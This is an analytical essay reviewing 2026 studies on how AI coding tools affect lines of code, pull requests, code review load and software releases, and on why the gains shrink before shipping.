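In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. Developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year.

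The study covers autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that work on tasks alone. For developers who adopted all three, the estimated effects shrink at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 times |
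| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People quote two pairs of figures from this study, and both are right. All three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If both inputs count equally, and human effort stays fixed at 1, the standard formula with this elasticity is

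output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × 1)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code then raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with exponents of −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. With those exponents and the same equal weights, unlimited code would double output.

Review can't explain most of the drop, though. Lines of code rose 17-fold but pull requests only 2.5-fold, and that gap arises before anyone reviews a pull request. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code. Counting releases can also understate output, because a team that releases monthly still makes 12 releases a year if it doubles the number of features in each.

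The researchers also found that since mid-2025 the number of new applications had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen more mildly on Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data exclude software that firms build for themselves or sell to other businesses, a category that includes much of complex engineering.

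Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have better data on firms, from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They use differences in when firms adopted AI tools. Their main measure of output is the number of issues resolved in Jira, a task-management program. A team resolves an issue once the finished code is in use.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November version of the paper, which covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the last result is only borderline significant. On these figures, the number of resolved issues per pull request fell by about 16%.

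In the August version, Chen and Stratton checked whether this was because issues had become bigger. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average had changed. Larger pieces of work therefore seem less likely to distort the count of issues than the count of releases.

### How reviewers have coped

At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, reviews slowed. According to Woodruff, the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took almost 60% longer. Reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change, and according to the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision.

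The average number of pull requests awaiting approval equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait. With 35.7% more pull requests taking 56.1% longer, about 2.1 times as many would be waiting at any moment.

Chen and Stratton also estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%, almost exactly matching the 44% rise in lines of code. This is some of the best evidence for the argument's fifth premise, that checking grows with output, especially since 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. Firms also cannot easily add reviewers, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code.

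These results led Woodruff to retract a claim made two days earlier that most teams facing large amounts of AI-written code approve it without proper scrutiny. The longer reviews and extra comments suggest that the typical firm in this study read more carefully. Woodruff still suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

At one mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, reviewers did approve more code without comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The engineers reached the target in April 2026, the tenth month.

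| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, they could attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 among both users and non-users, perhaps because of AI review or better tools outside the company's usage logs. The effect of AI could therefore be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold. They consider this close to a best case, because the company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. Adopting AI raised pull requests per developer by 44% in codebases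 started since 2022, but the estimate for older codebases was 12% and not statistically significant.

The typical pull request grew, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

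The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through careful human review, rather than by speeding up that review. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. By April 2026, the average developer was also using $856 of Claude Code a month, or about $19 per pull request.

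Meta responded to similar pressure by formally exempting some changes from human review. Adams and colleagues report that the number of lines in a typical change merged by a person rose by 106% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes to agents. If both increases apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines a month. Reviewers reached a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review.

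Meta responded with RADAR, the system described earlier that merges low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Houck reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000, or about 62%. The median change took less than a third as long to close. RADAR's changes had about a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes, though RADAR selects the safest changes.

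Human reviewers in public projects are writing fewer comments per line of code, even when the code shows no sign of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no sign of AI use. Longer pull requests may account for part of the drop, since a reviewer who leaves two comments on a 200-line change instead of a 100-line one has left half as many per line.

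The firms Chen and Stratton studied moved in the opposite direction, with comments rising faster than lines of code. One possible explanation is that reviewers read more carefully at first and give up when there is too much code to review. At the company in He's study, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the end, while many of the 655 firms probably used AI less. Nobody has tested this explanation, and differences in how firms organize review could also account for the contrast.

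A survey by LeadDev, a media company for software engineers, suggests that most firms still have people read the code. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports that 45% of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Of the respondents, 38% said reviews had become slower and 25% said they had become faster.

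In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots, as discussed earlier. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so agents' reviews often supplement human review. Human reviews vary in depth, since 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail.

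CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if firms believe review is their main problem. People who care about code review may also have been more likely to respond. Even so, fewer than half of respondents chose review capacity as the biggest bottleneck.

### What a stable revert rate shows

At He's company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly while agents wrote more of the changes and people reviewed a smaller share of them. This is evidence against the argument that unsupervised code is too faulty to use. If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors that nothing else would find, reducing human review should have caused more failures, and engineers would have had to reverse the changes responsible.

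Chen and Stratton similarly found that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, although the number of pull requests rose by more than a third. That implies fewer reported bugs per pull request. But people at these firms still did most of the reviewing, so the result is better evidence about supervised agents than about unsupervised ones.

A stable revert rate doesn't show that quality held steady, because a faulty change is reverted only if an engineer notices the error and chooses to undo the change. Suppose that 5% of changes are faulty, and engineers notice and revert a fifth of those. The revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 10%, but engineers who no longer know the code notice and revert only a tenth of them, the revert rate is still 1%. The faulty changes left in place, however, have risen from 4% to 9% of all changes.

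Some faults also take longer to appear than a study's follow-up period, as the one in Microsoft's July 2026 update did. The problems caused by a tangled design may never lead to a revert.

Engineers can also repair a fault instead of reverting the change, and agents make repairs easier. At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer by April 2026, after adjustment for other influences, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes cleared up old problems that nobody had had time for or repaired new mistakes by agents. They checked whether developers were more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, and found no significant difference. But they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as that code, so this test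 could easily miss a real effect.

The number of failures can also grow when the failure rate stays constant. Reverts per developer at the company rose 1.4-fold, more slowly than pull requests but still a substantial increase in the number of changes that went wrong. The study did not measure the value of the additional changes or the harm each failure did, so it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

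He and colleagues therefore claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Counts of defects that reached production, weighted by the damage they did, would be more informative, but only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations track such defects. Most firms apparently don't collect the data they would need to judge whether skipping reviews is safe.

### Is review the main constraint?

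Slower reviews do not by themselves reduce how much a firm produces. If approval takes 31 hours instead of 20, each change arrives 11 hours later, but the team can still complete as many changes per month. Output falls if the queue keeps growing or if engineers spend time on reviews and revisions that they would otherwise spend on new work. The shift of labor from coding to review is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the delays are.

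Woodruff attributes the gap between pull requests and resolved issues to reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. The higher share of changes that need revision supports this, but review is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because revised changes usually still get merged and some of the additional pull requests may have contained improvements that never had a Jira issue.

The company in He's study shows that a firm can ease the review bottleneck if it accepts less human review. Pull requests per developer doubled, but the share merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The study doesn't report how many features reached customers or how much customers valued them, so the bottleneck may have moved from review to a later stage.

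**Deciding what to build** may limit output more than coding or review does. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI speeds up only the middle layer. It argues that more capable models alone will not be enough to speed up the other two. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and release processes among the older obstacles to shipping software. But it also cites Fiona Fung of Anthropic as saying that verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks for the Claude Code team.

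Demirer's results for autocomplete support the idea that some of the obstacles predate coding agents. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%. Developers using it still wrote each pull request themselves, so the large number of agent-written pull requests can't explain that gap.

Some of the gains may also go into work that these studies don't count as output. Jellyfish, which supplied the data for Chen and Stratton's study, suggests that engineers may use the time they save to test more or clean up old code. It also suggests that cautious firms use AI mostly on low-risk maintenance, where even a large gain in speed adds few features. Both explanations are plausible, and the extra testing and cleanup would benefit the firm even though a count of resolved issues leaves them out.

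Weak demand could explain why the new applications did not increase total use. A growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional applications were poor or whether people need time to discover them. People also have limited time to use applications, so doubling the number available might not raise total use even if the software were excellent.

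If firms had run out of useful software to build, they would probably employ fewer engineers as each one became more productive. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment, but their estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Firms may also take a while to change their hiring, so the evidence is too weak to dismiss low demand.

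**Slow adjustment** would mean the gap is partly temporary. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms reorganized work and trained staff. At the company they studied, adopting AI initially raised a developer's pull requests by about 12%, and developers who went on to use it more saw larger gains. They caution that productive developers may also use AI more, so heavy use may not have caused all of that difference.

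Chen and Stratton's successive results are slight evidence of such a process. In August, with data up to March 2026, they found no significant rise in resolved issues and could rule out a rise above 12%. In November, with data up to August, their best estimate was a rise of 13.7%. More capable agents or better review practices could explain the higher estimate, but the set of firms also changed between the versions, and the November estimate is still uncertain.

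Figures from CircleCI, which sells software that builds and tests code automatically, are mixed. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate for code on teams' main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing failures faster. But activity on changes not yet merged had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and most teams were not shipping any faster. Teams seem to have become better at handling agents' mistakes before getting better at finishing the additional work.

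Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review accelerates as fast as coding. The researchers built their model around the effect of review on output, so it can show how much review might matter, but not whether something else would limit output first.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer's team expects better AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks. A firm could test whether review is the bottleneck limiting its releases by giving a random half of its teams enough extra reviewers to clear their queues. The test would show that review had been limiting releases if those teams then released more features than the others, but not if their approved changes piled up while managers decided what to release.
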